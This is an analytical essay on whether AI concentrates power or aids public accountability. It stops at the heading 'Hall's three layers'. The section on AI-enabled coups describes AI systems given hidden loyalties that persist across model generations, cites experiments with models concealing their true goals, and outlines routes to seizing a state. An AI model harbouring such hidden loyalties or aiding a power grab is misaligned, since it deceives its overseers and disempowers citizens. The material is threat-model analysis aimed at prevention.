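# Whether AI Entrenches the Powerful or Lets the Public Hold Them to Account

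## What the dispute is about

Public authorities use computer programs, increasingly AI systems, to choose tax returns for audit, decide on visas, tell police where to focus and screen welfare claims. Companies use similar programs to assess borrowers and job applicants. Researchers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whom this will serve in the long run. One side expects AI to strengthen the people who already hold power. Rulers and companies have long been limited by the possibility that their officials, soldiers or employees might refuse to cooperate, and they need fewer of these people if software can do the work. The other side expects AI to make the powerful easier to watch. Software can search contracts, budgets and court files for signs of wrongdoing, and engineers can design the programs an agency uses to make decisions so that outsiders can check whether it followed its own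 rules.

Both sides agree that governments already use AI. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey chapter from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government (Germany and the United States did not take part). Thirty-one used it for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 12 used it to strengthen oversight and accountability. Only 11 of the 36 audit their AI systems after deployment, and six keep an open register of the algorithms in use.

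### Two meanings of "governance tool"

The phrase "AI governance tool" has two nearly opposite meanings, and readers who move between the two literatures can easily miss the change. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2019) use "algorithmic governance tools" to mean the AI that agencies use to govern people. In *Risky Analysis*, an international review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) mean tools for checking AI systems, such as questionnaires, step-by-step procedures, scoring schemes and software that tests another program for bias. A program that looks for welfare fraud is a governance tool in the first sense, and the bias test an auditor runs on that program is a governance tool in the second.

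Both the AI used to govern and the tools used to check it can help or do harm. Engstrom and Ho think that well-managed AI can make state action more accurate and equitable, but warn that poor management can erode human expertise inside agencies. Kaye and Dixon found that checking tools often lack quality control and can create false confidence. A bad test is arguably worse than none if it leads people to trust a bad program.

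Some systems are hard to place on either side of the dispute because the state uses them to monitor its own officials and contractors. Brazil's Alice, for example, scans public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023, according to the OECD, it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits. A program that scans welfare claims does a similar job, but it monitors people with far less power. It is hard to say how often governments use such systems on themselves for the benefit of outsiders. In *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a 2025 review of 200 government uses, the OECD judged that about a third could improve accountability or the detection of anomalies, while only a small proportion could open up opportunities for citizens, civil society groups or businesses. The OECD cautions that its sample does not generalise.

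### Accountability needs someone to answer to

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens that much of the later literature builds on, follows other historians in tracing the word "accountability" to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they possessed. Today the word means the reverse, that citizens hold the authorities to account. A program that screens claimants for fraud makes people answer to the authorities, as William did, while the hopeful side of the AI debate wants AI to help citizens hold the authorities to account.

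Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official, agency or company obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is the body that hears the explanation, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or the electorate. In the first of three stages, the actor tells the forum what it did and why. The forum can then question both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

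The "may" in that last clause means that consequences need only be possible. A forum that approves of everything it sees can still hold an actor to account, as long as it could have imposed consequences. For Bovens, this possibility separates accountability from the voluntary release of information. Consequences can include a fine, a resignation or bad publicity, but they need not be punishments. A forum may also have the power to block or amend the decision itself, which matters most to someone whose benefits have stopped.

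The forum that finds a fault does not always have the power to fix it, either. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the agency, and any of them may fail to act on the evidence.

Transparency contributes to only the first of the three stages of accountability, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Bovens calls open government a prerequisite, but publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it or the agency to answer questions about it. Disclosure can also fail to inform. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, point out that experts often struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its source code. In machine learning,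 the program derives its decision rule from data, so the code shows how the program learns but not the rule itself. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the example of Reddit, which once published code showing how it moderates content. Leading computer scientists interpreted that code in conflicting ways.

### Power, oligarchy and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. It covers the power a benefits agency has over a claimant and the power a supplier may have over the agency, neither of which is sinister in itself.

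Oligarchy is rule, formal or in effect, by a small group whose position rests on wealth or control of key resources. A country can hold regular elections and still be an oligarchy if the same few owners get their way whoever wins. Entrenchment is a change that makes it harder to remove or constrain those who now hold power. Either can exist without the other. An elected government with no wealthy allies can entrench itself by weakening the courts, and an oligarchy that depends on oil revenue can collapse when the price of oil falls.

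The pessimists must be warning about more than unequal power, since every known society has that. Stead and Hobbs grant that repressive regimes and severe economic inequality already do grave harm, but they reserve the word "extreme" for a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and in which the resulting order sustains itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". All of these conditions must hold. If an agency wrongly stops a thousand people's benefits, the harm is serious, but the case falls well short of the definition if a court can reverse the decisions and voters can replace the minister.

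Still, small cases can show what irreversibility looks like. *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a 2024 paper by Bogiatzis-Gibbons that argues for democratic control of AI, describes an American state that withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but whose social work remained automated and deskilled. The case is some evidence that a government can find it hard to go back, but very weak evidence that a handful of people could one day rule without everybody else. The argument over AI and power suffers when writers treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

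### One agency, 50,000 claims

Suppose a benefits agency receives 50,000 claims and a program selects 1,000 of them for fraud review. The agency bought the program from a private firm and withholds payment on the selected claims during the review. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites real welfare programmes in the United States and India in which error-prone AI falsely flagged people for fraud.

An honest claimant could be among the 1,000 for several reasons. The rule may be a bad one, perhaps because it treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. The rule may be sensible but the program may contain a mistake. Her file may list someone else's earnings. Or all three may be in order, and an official with a grudge added her name by hand. Kroll and colleagues imagine a taxpayer under audit who has the same suspicion and asks, "Was I really chosen by the rule"?

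The usual proposals for checking such a program deal with different items on that list.

Transparency means that the agency publishes the rule or the program's code. The claimant can then object to the part about changes of address, but she cannot tell whether the published rule put her on the list. The agency also has a legitimate reason to withhold some of the rule, because cheats can learn from it what to avoid.

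In an audit, someone with access goes through the records, or feeds the program invented claims that differ in a single detail and compares the results. This can uncover a pattern that no individual claimant could see. But Kroll and colleagues stress that a test reveals little about untested inputs, even ones that differ very slightly from those tested, and that someone can rewrite a program's log of its own actions just like any other file.

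In cryptographic verification, the agency mathematically seals its rule and its data before the selection, then publishes a proof that this rule, applied to this data, yields exactly these 1,000 claims. Checking the proof doesn't require opening any claimant's file, and it would reveal a name added by hand. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, which means that the agency decided every case under the same rule, fixed in advance. They add that a rule can pass this test and still be bad policy.

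Formal verification is a mathematical proof that, for every possible input, a program satisfies its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. It rules out programming mistakes but not flaws in the specification. If the specification treats a change of address as suspicious, the verified program will always do so too.

All four could miss the stranger's earnings in the claimant's file. An auditor might find them by luck. The claimant would spot them at once if someone showed her the file, but someone would also have to listen to her. Lawyers therefore emphasize contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision before someone who can change it.

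### Who can know, and who can change anything

The claimant knows for certain that her payment has stopped, and she knows her own circumstances better than any database records them. In American law, due process requires agencies to give individuals notice and an opportunity to be heard, and Citron (2008) explains in *Technological Due Process* how automation makes that protection less secure. If the claimant wins her challenge, she changes one decision out of 50,000. Kroll and colleagues note that people who check only their own cases have no reason to report departures from the rule that favour them, and they cannot detect discrimination, which appears only when someone compares many cases. In the OECD's survey, only eight of 36 countries even had mechanisms for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI in government.

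A court can do more, since it can demand documents, question officials and overturn the decision. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed legal standards. But a court has to wait for somebody to sue. Even then, the judge may need an expert to explain the code, and the vendor may object to handing it over. Bunnell (2021), in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, argues that strong trade-secret protection in American courts, combined with weak state open-records laws, can let even fundamentally flawed algorithms escape scrutiny.

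The minister has the widest formal powers of the four. She can change the rule, suspend the program or cancel the contract without waiting for a complaint. But she relies on her officials to explain the program, and they understand roughly what the vendor told them. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) lists the oversight problems that come with reliance on procurement among the older worries about government technology that AI now makes more pressing. The minister is the forum to which officials answer, but she also answers to parliament for what they do, so she may have to explain any fault she uncovers. Some ministers will investigate anyway, but it would be unwise to design a system that assumes they all will.

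That leaves the vendor, which knows most about how the program works and can change all future selections with an update. If the program learned its rule from data, though, even the vendor may be unable to say why one claim ranked above another. The vendor is answerable to the agency under a contract, but in most cases it owes the claimant nothing directly. Lechterman describes a similar arrangement at the World Bank, which by one well-known analysis is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A vendor and a claimant could therefore disagree about whether the vendor is accountable, and both be right.

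When something goes wrong, all these parties can blame one another. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a policy that an outsider struggles to establish who did what. The fault could lie in the minister's rule, the official's data or the vendor's code. Better technical evidence could help a great deal in finding it, and on this point the hopeful side's case seems well supported.

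### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about whether evidence leads to correction. Suppose the agency installs every check that engineers can offer, and one of them proves that 40 of the 1,000 names did not come from the rule. Someone would still have to restore those 40 people's payments and find out who added their names, and that might not happen. The hopeful side tends to assume that the main thing missing is proof of wrongdoing, so stronger proof that is easier to get will bring more correction. The pessimists reply that the powerful have often survived exposure, and that they yielded when other people could hurt them by striking, voting or refusing orders. If AI weakens those pressures, better proof may change little. The OECD's survey doesn't strongly support either side, since most countries now have a body that oversees or advises on AI in government, but those bodies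 mostly issue guidance and do little enforcement.

The other question is who controls the checks. Somebody writes the rule and the specification, chooses the auditor, runs the machines that produce the proofs and has the authority to switch them off. If the agency does all of this itself, even a flawless proof shows only that it followed its own rules. Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore wants an authority independent of the executive to supervise government use of AI. That authority would still need standards to check against. Lechterman argues that accountability can be used to verify compliance with standards people have already settled, but not to decide what those standards should be. For example, whether changes of address belong in a fraud rule is a political choice, and whoever makes it shapes all 50,000 decisions before any check begins.

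The two questions also affect each other. An agency can tolerate a check that has no consequences for it, but once findings reliably lead to reversed decisions and lost jobs, officials with something to hide have a strong reason to want control of that check.

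## The case that AI entrenches those who already hold power

An official who wants to secretly add names to a fraud list usually needs help. A clerk has to enter the names and a technician has to switch off any check that would reveal them, and either one can refuse or call a journalist. Bigger abuses need more helpers. The main argument that AI will entrench the powerful is that it will make them less dependent on other people. A separate argument is based on who owns the technology, and it relies much less on guesses about what future machines can do.

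### Why rulers have needed other people

In September 2026 Dean Ball set out the cooperation argument in the opening post of AI Futures, a blog by the team he leads at OpenAI, stressing that the views were his own and not the company's. In his account, the modern state grew out of long bargaining among the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people at large. The people could bargain because power depended on their labour. Soldiers, police officers and a vast bureaucracy made up a government's monopoly on legitimate force, and taxes on what people earned or produced paid for it, so rulers needed all of these people to cooperate.

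A ruler's need for other people's cooperation limits him even when nobody refuses. Everyone who helps carry out an order has a small power to block it. One soldier who won't fire changes very little, but a ruler who expects a whole regiment to refuse won't give the order. A ruler who often has to worry about this will try to keep soldiers and taxpayers content by offering them wages, legal rights or eventually the vote.

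Ball worries that AI could remove the need for each kind of helper. Autonomous systems could let a state use force without willing soldiers or police. Data centres could generate the revenue that now comes from human work, and software could run much of the bureaucracy. Such a state could ignore popular discontent because the discontented would have nothing left to withhold. Ball adds that people could lose their influence even while still voting for representatives. A court ruling against a president, for instance, works only if officials obey it, so it would have no effect if software carried out the president's orders regardless.

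Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes a less visible form of the same loss. She argues that bureaucrats who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy, and that autocrats with AI surveillance will find and remove them unless democracies respond with new law. This can happen even if AI replaces no one. In the benefits agency with 50,000 claims, an employee who notices 40 unexplained names might copy the list for a reporter. Software that records who opens which file could identify her by the afternoon. This threat is more pressing than talk of robot armies might suggest, because it requires no great advance in AI.

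The cooperation argument has limits, because rulers have never needed everyone's cooperation. Many regimes have lasted for decades on the loyalty of an armed minority, and enslaved and colonised people supplied enormous amounts of labour with little say. Officials who can refuse orders don't always do so for the public's sake, either. The same habits that lead them to stall an unlawful order can lead them to stall a lawful reform that voters asked for.

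Revenue that bypasses workers need not produce tyranny. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive if AI makes a government less dependent on its taxpayers, which is mildly reassuring. But no state has ever been able to do without soldiers and officials as well, so Norway is little evidence of whether those institutions could survive that change.

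### How a small group could seize a state

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the cooperation argument to its extreme. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The AI they consider would surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They accepted that AI was nowhere near this when they wrote. They cited several industry leaders who expected human-level AI within about a decade, but also a survey of researchers whose median answers ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone.

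The scenario depends partly on how many AI systems one company could run. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equivalent to 100 million H100s, a chip that AI companies commonly used when they wrote. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the company gets 40% of that in practice, the total is roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. So if AI systems used computation as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them continuously.

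The range spans a factor of 10,000 and depends on a big assumption, so the exact figures are unreliable. But even a million expert workers would outnumber the British civil service, and they could all answer to one person.

Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier. The most obvious is that an AI workforce could be loyal to a single office-holder. Human soldiers swear to serve a constitution, and some take that oath seriously, whereas a head of state could press for military AI that follows their orders even when those orders are illegal. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but think competition with rivals could easily push them to adopt such systems too quickly. Loyal AI in civilian ministries would also help with surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents. After a coup, the new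 rulers could break a general strike by replacing the strikers with AI, and could later replace the allies who helped them win.

AI could also have hidden loyalties. A system might appear to serve the law and the public while secretly advancing the interests of whoever arranged its loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders inside AI companies pose the greatest risk, because these companies will increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, and a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without any employee knowing. They point to experiments in which researchers produced models that concealed their true goals until they could act on them. These experiments show that such a model is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has secretly built one to seize power.

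Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Only a handful of organisations develop frontier AI, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number further. If AI becomes better than people at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or the officials who supervise it, might then keep the best models to themselves for security reasons. They could develop new weapons without the human engineers who might otherwise blow the whistle, or hack into the autonomous systems that an army already uses. They might not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept the other units from intervening.

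These features can reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an AI that is excellent at strategy could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army, and a chief executive could use the best research models to hide a loyalty in an AI system where outside auditors won't find it.

Davidson and colleagues describe what AI would make possible rather than predict what will happen, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They think the most plausible culprit is someone who at first wants much less. Whether a seizure of power becomes possible depends on decisions that outsiders could observe. Both kinds of disloyal AI do most of their damage once a government or an army has deployed them. They want governments to buy military AI from several providers and to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They believe such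 measures could make the risk very low, but concede that a powerful leader might remove many of them first.

### The loyalty-competence trade-off

A general who is good enough to win wars is also well placed to turn the army on the ruler, so dictators have tended to promote people for loyalty and tolerate their mediocrity. Their governments therefore run badly and cope poorly with crises. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. It has also given people living under dictatorships some protection, because secret police chosen for loyalty miss things.

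The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that AI gives autocrats two ways to deal with subordinates they can't trust. The first is to watch them more closely. Software can flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. China's Zero Trust system, which cross-checked government databases to catch corrupt officials, was an early attempt. The second is to replace them. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and noted with satisfaction that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she interrupted a Russian television news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

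Some governments now talk about replacement on a much larger scale. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. A year earlier, Russia's minister for digital development told a Moscow forum that AI could replace half of the country's officials, perhaps slightly more. These are politicians' promises and may not be fulfilled. Their effect would also depend heavily on which jobs were automated. Automating the police and censors leaves far fewer people who could refuse an order, whereas automating parking permits and visa renewals mainly saves money.

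Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that AI can free autocrats from depending on other people. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler can't judge the engineers' work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the guard that protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne. The engineers influence which threats the system flags and which warnings reach the ruler. If they struck a deal with a challenger, they could delay the alerts by a few hours, and the ruler might never learn why.

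The Russian government seems to have noticed its dependence on tech workers. When IT specialists began to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it offered tech workers terms that few other groups of young Russian men got. It deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it ordered mobilisation seven months later, it excused them from that too.

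Most autocracies can't build frontier AI, so many of the AI systems that keep their rulers in power will be foreign. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the UAE's flagship project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models from Anthropic, another American developer. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the department lifted the order on June 30. A decision in Washington could stop a government from functioning if it had handed half of its operations to rented models.

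An autocrat's dependence on engineers is a good reply to the claim that one person could soon rule alone, but a much weaker reply to the claim that a small group could. An autocrat who once depended on hundreds of thousands of soldiers and clerks, and now depends on a few hundred specialists, has far fewer people to keep happy, and cheap mortgages may be enough to keep them loyal. The specialists' power to refuse also does little to protect everyone else. Soldiers come from ordinary families and may hesitate to shoot at people like their own parents, while a well-paid engineer who betrays the ruler may only be helping a rival general. Engineers would also have less power over the ruler if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky and Schneier don't expect that in the foreseeable future, but Davidson and colleagues base their scenario on it, and much of their disagreement depends on this one forecast.

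### What surveillance can and cannot do

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that rulers still need people to act on what their software finds. A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to arrest her, and the regime's agents can shirk, defect or disobey as they always could. Until robots can make arrests, the argument that AI frees rulers from needing others' cooperation applies to surveillance but not to enforcement.

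*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, attributes a separate difficulty with prediction to the threshold that every predictive system needs. The program gives each person a score, and someone must decide how high a score has to be before the police act. The police will arrest many harmless people and cause a backlash if the threshold is low, but miss real threats if it is high.

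Suppose a country has ten million adults, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the government, and a program that flags 90% of plotters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on the list is a plotter. Now suppose the police raise the threshold until the program flags only one innocent person in 10,000 but still catches half of the plotters. The list shrinks to about 1,500 names, but it misses 500 plotters. Better software improves both figures, but as long as plotters are rare and hard to tell from everyone else, the police still have to choose between flagging more innocent people and missing more plotters. According to the article, this is why China has gone through cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening.

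This argument assumes that the regime minds arresting the innocent. A regime that wants to frighten an entire population may not, and mistakes can even help it, because people who don't know what the program flags will avoid anything that might look suspicious. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, is generally sceptical about how much AI helps dictators. Yet it accepts that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. It also says that the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang have combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population on a previously unimaginable scale. Xinjiang shows that AI can strengthen repression without replacing the police, but it is weaker evidence for the cooperation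 argument, because the state there still relies on many willing officers.

### Who owns the technology

The cooperation argument is mostly about states, and much of it concerns AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas the ownership argument is about wealth that already exists. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that if AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive, antitrust policy was robust and inequality was low by historical standards, the country would very likely have contained most of the damage. Instead, AI has arrived in an America that he considers strongly oligarchic, with wealth more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century.

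Krugman argues that very rich people use their political influence to obtain low taxes on capital, weak antitrust enforcement and weak protection for workers, and that these policies make them richer. A technology that pays off mainly for its owners would speed up this cycle. He allows for one way out, a backlash against oligarchy provoked by the impact of AI itself. His comparison with the 1950s can't be tested, and that decade's high taxes and strong unions had causes that might not have survived the arrival of AI.

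The combined wealth of the world's billionaires grew from about $4.5 trillion in 2010 to $14.2 trillion in 2024 and just over $20 trillion in 2026, according to figures from the economist Gabriel Zucman cited in HuffPost's *Hasta un milmillonario avisa de que la sociedad está a punto de romperse*. That is a rise of roughly 40% in the last two years, and the article names the technology sector as one of the main causes.

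When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the financier Steven Rattner calculated that its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the day's close (Herbst, *Fourteen to One*, 2026). The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined wealth of $432 billion. That is an average of nearly $82 million per insider and $9,600 per family. The gap partly reflects how wealth is measured. The shares could lose half their value in a bad month, and the total for the poorest third is low in part because debts cancel out much of what those families own. Still, most people with $82 million can easily get access to politicians.

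The ownership argument also depends on wealth leading to control of government, possibly through direct political influence. *Enough is enough*, an opinion article in IPS Journal, claims that a few politically connected billionaires already dictate the course of economies and societies, and it treats control over AI development, ownership of the media and the taxation of extreme wealth as closely related problems. The claim is sweeping, and the article relies more on the public's sense that the system is rigged than on cases in which owners got a policy that voters had rejected.

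Dependence on suppliers is a more specific mechanism. Lazar and Cuéllar, in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), warn that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state. This might happen at the benefits agency without a conspiracy. Suppose the agency buys a fraud program and, reasonably enough, stops hiring the people who used to review claims by hand. Ten years later the last of them has retired and the records are in the vendor's format. A new minister who dislikes the program has the legal power to cancel the contract, but 50,000 people are waiting for their money and only the vendor knows how to pay them. The vendor can then raise its price or resist an audit with little fear of losing the work. Something similar had begun in Bogiatzis-Gibbons's American state, where social work stayed automated and deskilled after the government withdrew its faulty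 fraud system.

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, have a similar worry about courts. They are comfortable with an independent judge choosing an AI tool and consulting it like a dictionary, but uneasy about large technology companies building one dominant product for the whole judiciary. A thousand judges using a dozen different tools will make a variety of mistakes, which appeal courts can compare. The owner of a single tool used by every judge could influence how the entire country reads a statute, perhaps without intending to.

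Sanders and Schneier's other main example is American health insurance. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme provide publicly funded cover to about thirty million people, and they make wide use of algorithms to approve and deny treatment. The federal government has also begun to pay vendors that use AI to reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful, which critics call a bounty on denying care. Sanders and Schneier point out that the same technology could speed up the approval of necessary treatment, but the government chose to pay for rejections. The patients affected had no direct part in that choice, though they can vote against the government that made it.

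### Checks that only reassure

An owner or agency facing criticism can always promise to have its system checked, and a weak check may serve it better than none. Kaye and Dixon warned about false confidence in 2023, when the field was young, and some of the tools they reviewed have presumably improved since. But a preprint by Sania, Ziosi and Barez, summarised in Bernard's *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (2026), suggests that the underlying problem remains.

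Sania, Ziosi and Barez examined six AI systems for mass surveillance, predictive policing or the manipulation of information, in both democracies and authoritarian states. One was the network of automated number-plate readers that Flock Safety sells to American neighbourhoods and businesses. The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to present-day oversight, and looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier. One of their six categories of features is "symbolic safeguards", accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement and that the powerful can exploit or co-opt. They distinguish these from the outright removal or weakening of oversight.

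The distinction is useful because a symbolic safeguard can be harder to fight than a missing one. Campaigners can demand an audit if an agency has none, but if the agency already has one that looks at the wrong thing and can't stop anything, the minister can cite the report in reply, and most people will lose interest. In Bovens's terms, the agency has explained itself in form only, to a forum that could never have imposed consequences.

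However, the study can't show how common such safeguards are. It covers only six systems, and the researchers picked ones that raised concern and had left enough records to study. They would have been unlikely to pick a program that an audit had quietly fixed.

### How likely is rule by a few?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a contributor to Forethought's newsletter who posts as nonplus, is unusual on this subject in giving numbers. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. In its estimate, the two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led by company bosses come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the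 means to stop it.

The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that both conditions hold would therefore count only about 11 or 12% towards an overall estimate, before adding anything for worlds where they don't. The author says that the ranges are wide and that the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can keep those guesses consistent with one another, but it can't make them more accurate. The estimate is too imprecise for 23% to be meaningfully different from 10% or 40%.

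The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total because it rests on reasoning that anyone can examine. If governments can restrain companies, the people most worth watching are those who already command armies and ministries. This is hard to reconcile with the ownership argument, in which companies have captured or outgrown the governments that should restrain them. Both arguments could be partly right, and both apply to the partnership between a president and an AI company.

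Much of this literature comes from a small circle, so agreement among these sources shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, works at Forethought, which also published the 23% estimate. She also wrote an influential overview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice.

Hadshar's overview for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, gives some of the best evidence against alarm. By its figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and global income inequality is falling. Power would have to become far more concentrated than it is now for a group of 25 to hold it. But almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so for most of humanity the question is whether AI will make existing rulers harder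 to remove.

Competition between AI developers is another reason for doubt. If several companies have models of similar ability, or if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, then no executive has a superhuman strategist that everyone else lacks. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is significantly higher with a single leading project, so they recommend sharing access. But they think a serious risk remains even with several equal competitors, and they expect that AI able to do its own research could turn a small lead into a large one. Close competition today is therefore only weak evidence that developers will stay close once AI can speed up its own development.

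A stronger reply is that equal access to AI does not give people equal power. A citizen with the same AI as the defence ministry still has no drones, no tax records and no authority to arrest anyone. Sanders and Schneier say AI enhances the power of whoever uses it, but if it doubles everyone's power, a ministry that was a thousand times stronger than a campaign group is still a thousand times stronger. Competition among developers mostly addresses the worry about exclusive access. It does little to preserve the ability of soldiers and officials to check a president by refusing orders, because the president could buy AI replacements for them in a competitive market.

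The threshold of 25 people also excludes much of what pessimists fear. A ruling class the size of Anthropic's shareholding staff would ordinarily be considered an oligarchy, but it would not count toward the 23%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. It would be hard to say exactly when voters had lost power.

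AI might entrench the powerful even if no oligarchs intend it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier paper by Kulveit and others, in which economies, cultures and states each drift away from what people want because the incentives that kept them responsive fade. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A minister may have perfect control over the benefits agency's software while claimants, and eventually voters, lose any way to influence the minister.

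How far the spread of AI offsets all this depends on what people lacked before they had it. AI doesn't give a campaign group soldiers, but if the group mainly lacked the staff to read ten thousand government contracts, a cheap model may help it more than it helps the ministry, which could always afford to hire readers.

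## The case that AI lets the public scrutinise the powerful

Much of what campaigners would like to know about their government is already public, but it is in budgets, contracts and lobbying registers that hardly anyone has time to read. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, argued on X that a lack of intelligence to process records has limited government accountability more than a lack of access to them. According to Blockchain.News' *AI for Government Accountability* (2026), he gave the example of a 4,000-page bill, which is legally public but hard to follow in practice. Until recently only investigative journalists, who were always few, had the skill and patience to get through such documents.

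Karpathy thinks AI can now do much of this reading for anyone. A language model could list the changes between two drafts of a bill, follow public money through a chain of contracts or compare a politician's votes with her speeches. It could also map which lobbyists work for which firms and which committees they approach.

The same tools would help people who don't suspect anyone of wrongdoing. *Making Government Readable*, an article by the New York watchdog Citizens Union, gives the example of a parent curious about a plan to rezone a school. The city has spent years putting its budgets, land-use applications and hearings online, so the parent has access to the records, but she will soon run into abbreviations such as ULURP and CEQR and be unable to understand what she is reading.

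### Turning legibility around

Karpathy took his central idea from *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book by the political scientist James C. Scott. A ruler can't easily tax or conscript people he can't identify. Over the centuries, states therefore imposed permanent surnames, uniform weights and measures, and maps that showed who owned which field. Scott called the result legibility. A clerk in the capital could now understand a village he had never visited, though only roughly, because local customs didn't fit on his forms. Karpathy wants citizens to use AI to make the state legible to them.

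Some people have started making governments easier to scrutinise. Harry Rushworth's Machinery of Government project, which Karpathy cites, is a navigable chart of the British state's dozens of departments and hundreds of public bodies. In *AI Makes the World More Legible*, the Indian blogger Bhuvan describes a team that uses language models to digitise the budgets of Indian states. These states have serious powers to tax and spend, but their budgets get a fraction of the scrutiny the national budget gets. Official documents in India are often scattered across badly designed websites in formats that older software couldn't read, and he reports that even cheap models now handle them well.

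However, states also changed society to make it easy to read, and they could punish people who refused to register. Citizens with a language model have no such power over the state. They can read only what an agency publishes, in categories the agency chose, and an agency that dislikes the attention may publish less. Bhuvan expects this reaction and cites the Trump administration's firing of the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

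Officials could also keep publishing but say less. Until 2000, American companies could give important information to favoured analysts first. That year the securities regulator required them to give it to all investors at once. Bhuvan notes that companies' public statements have since become heavily scripted, though he is unsure what to make of it. A politician who knows that software will compare every speech with every vote might well become just as careful.

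### Hall's three layers

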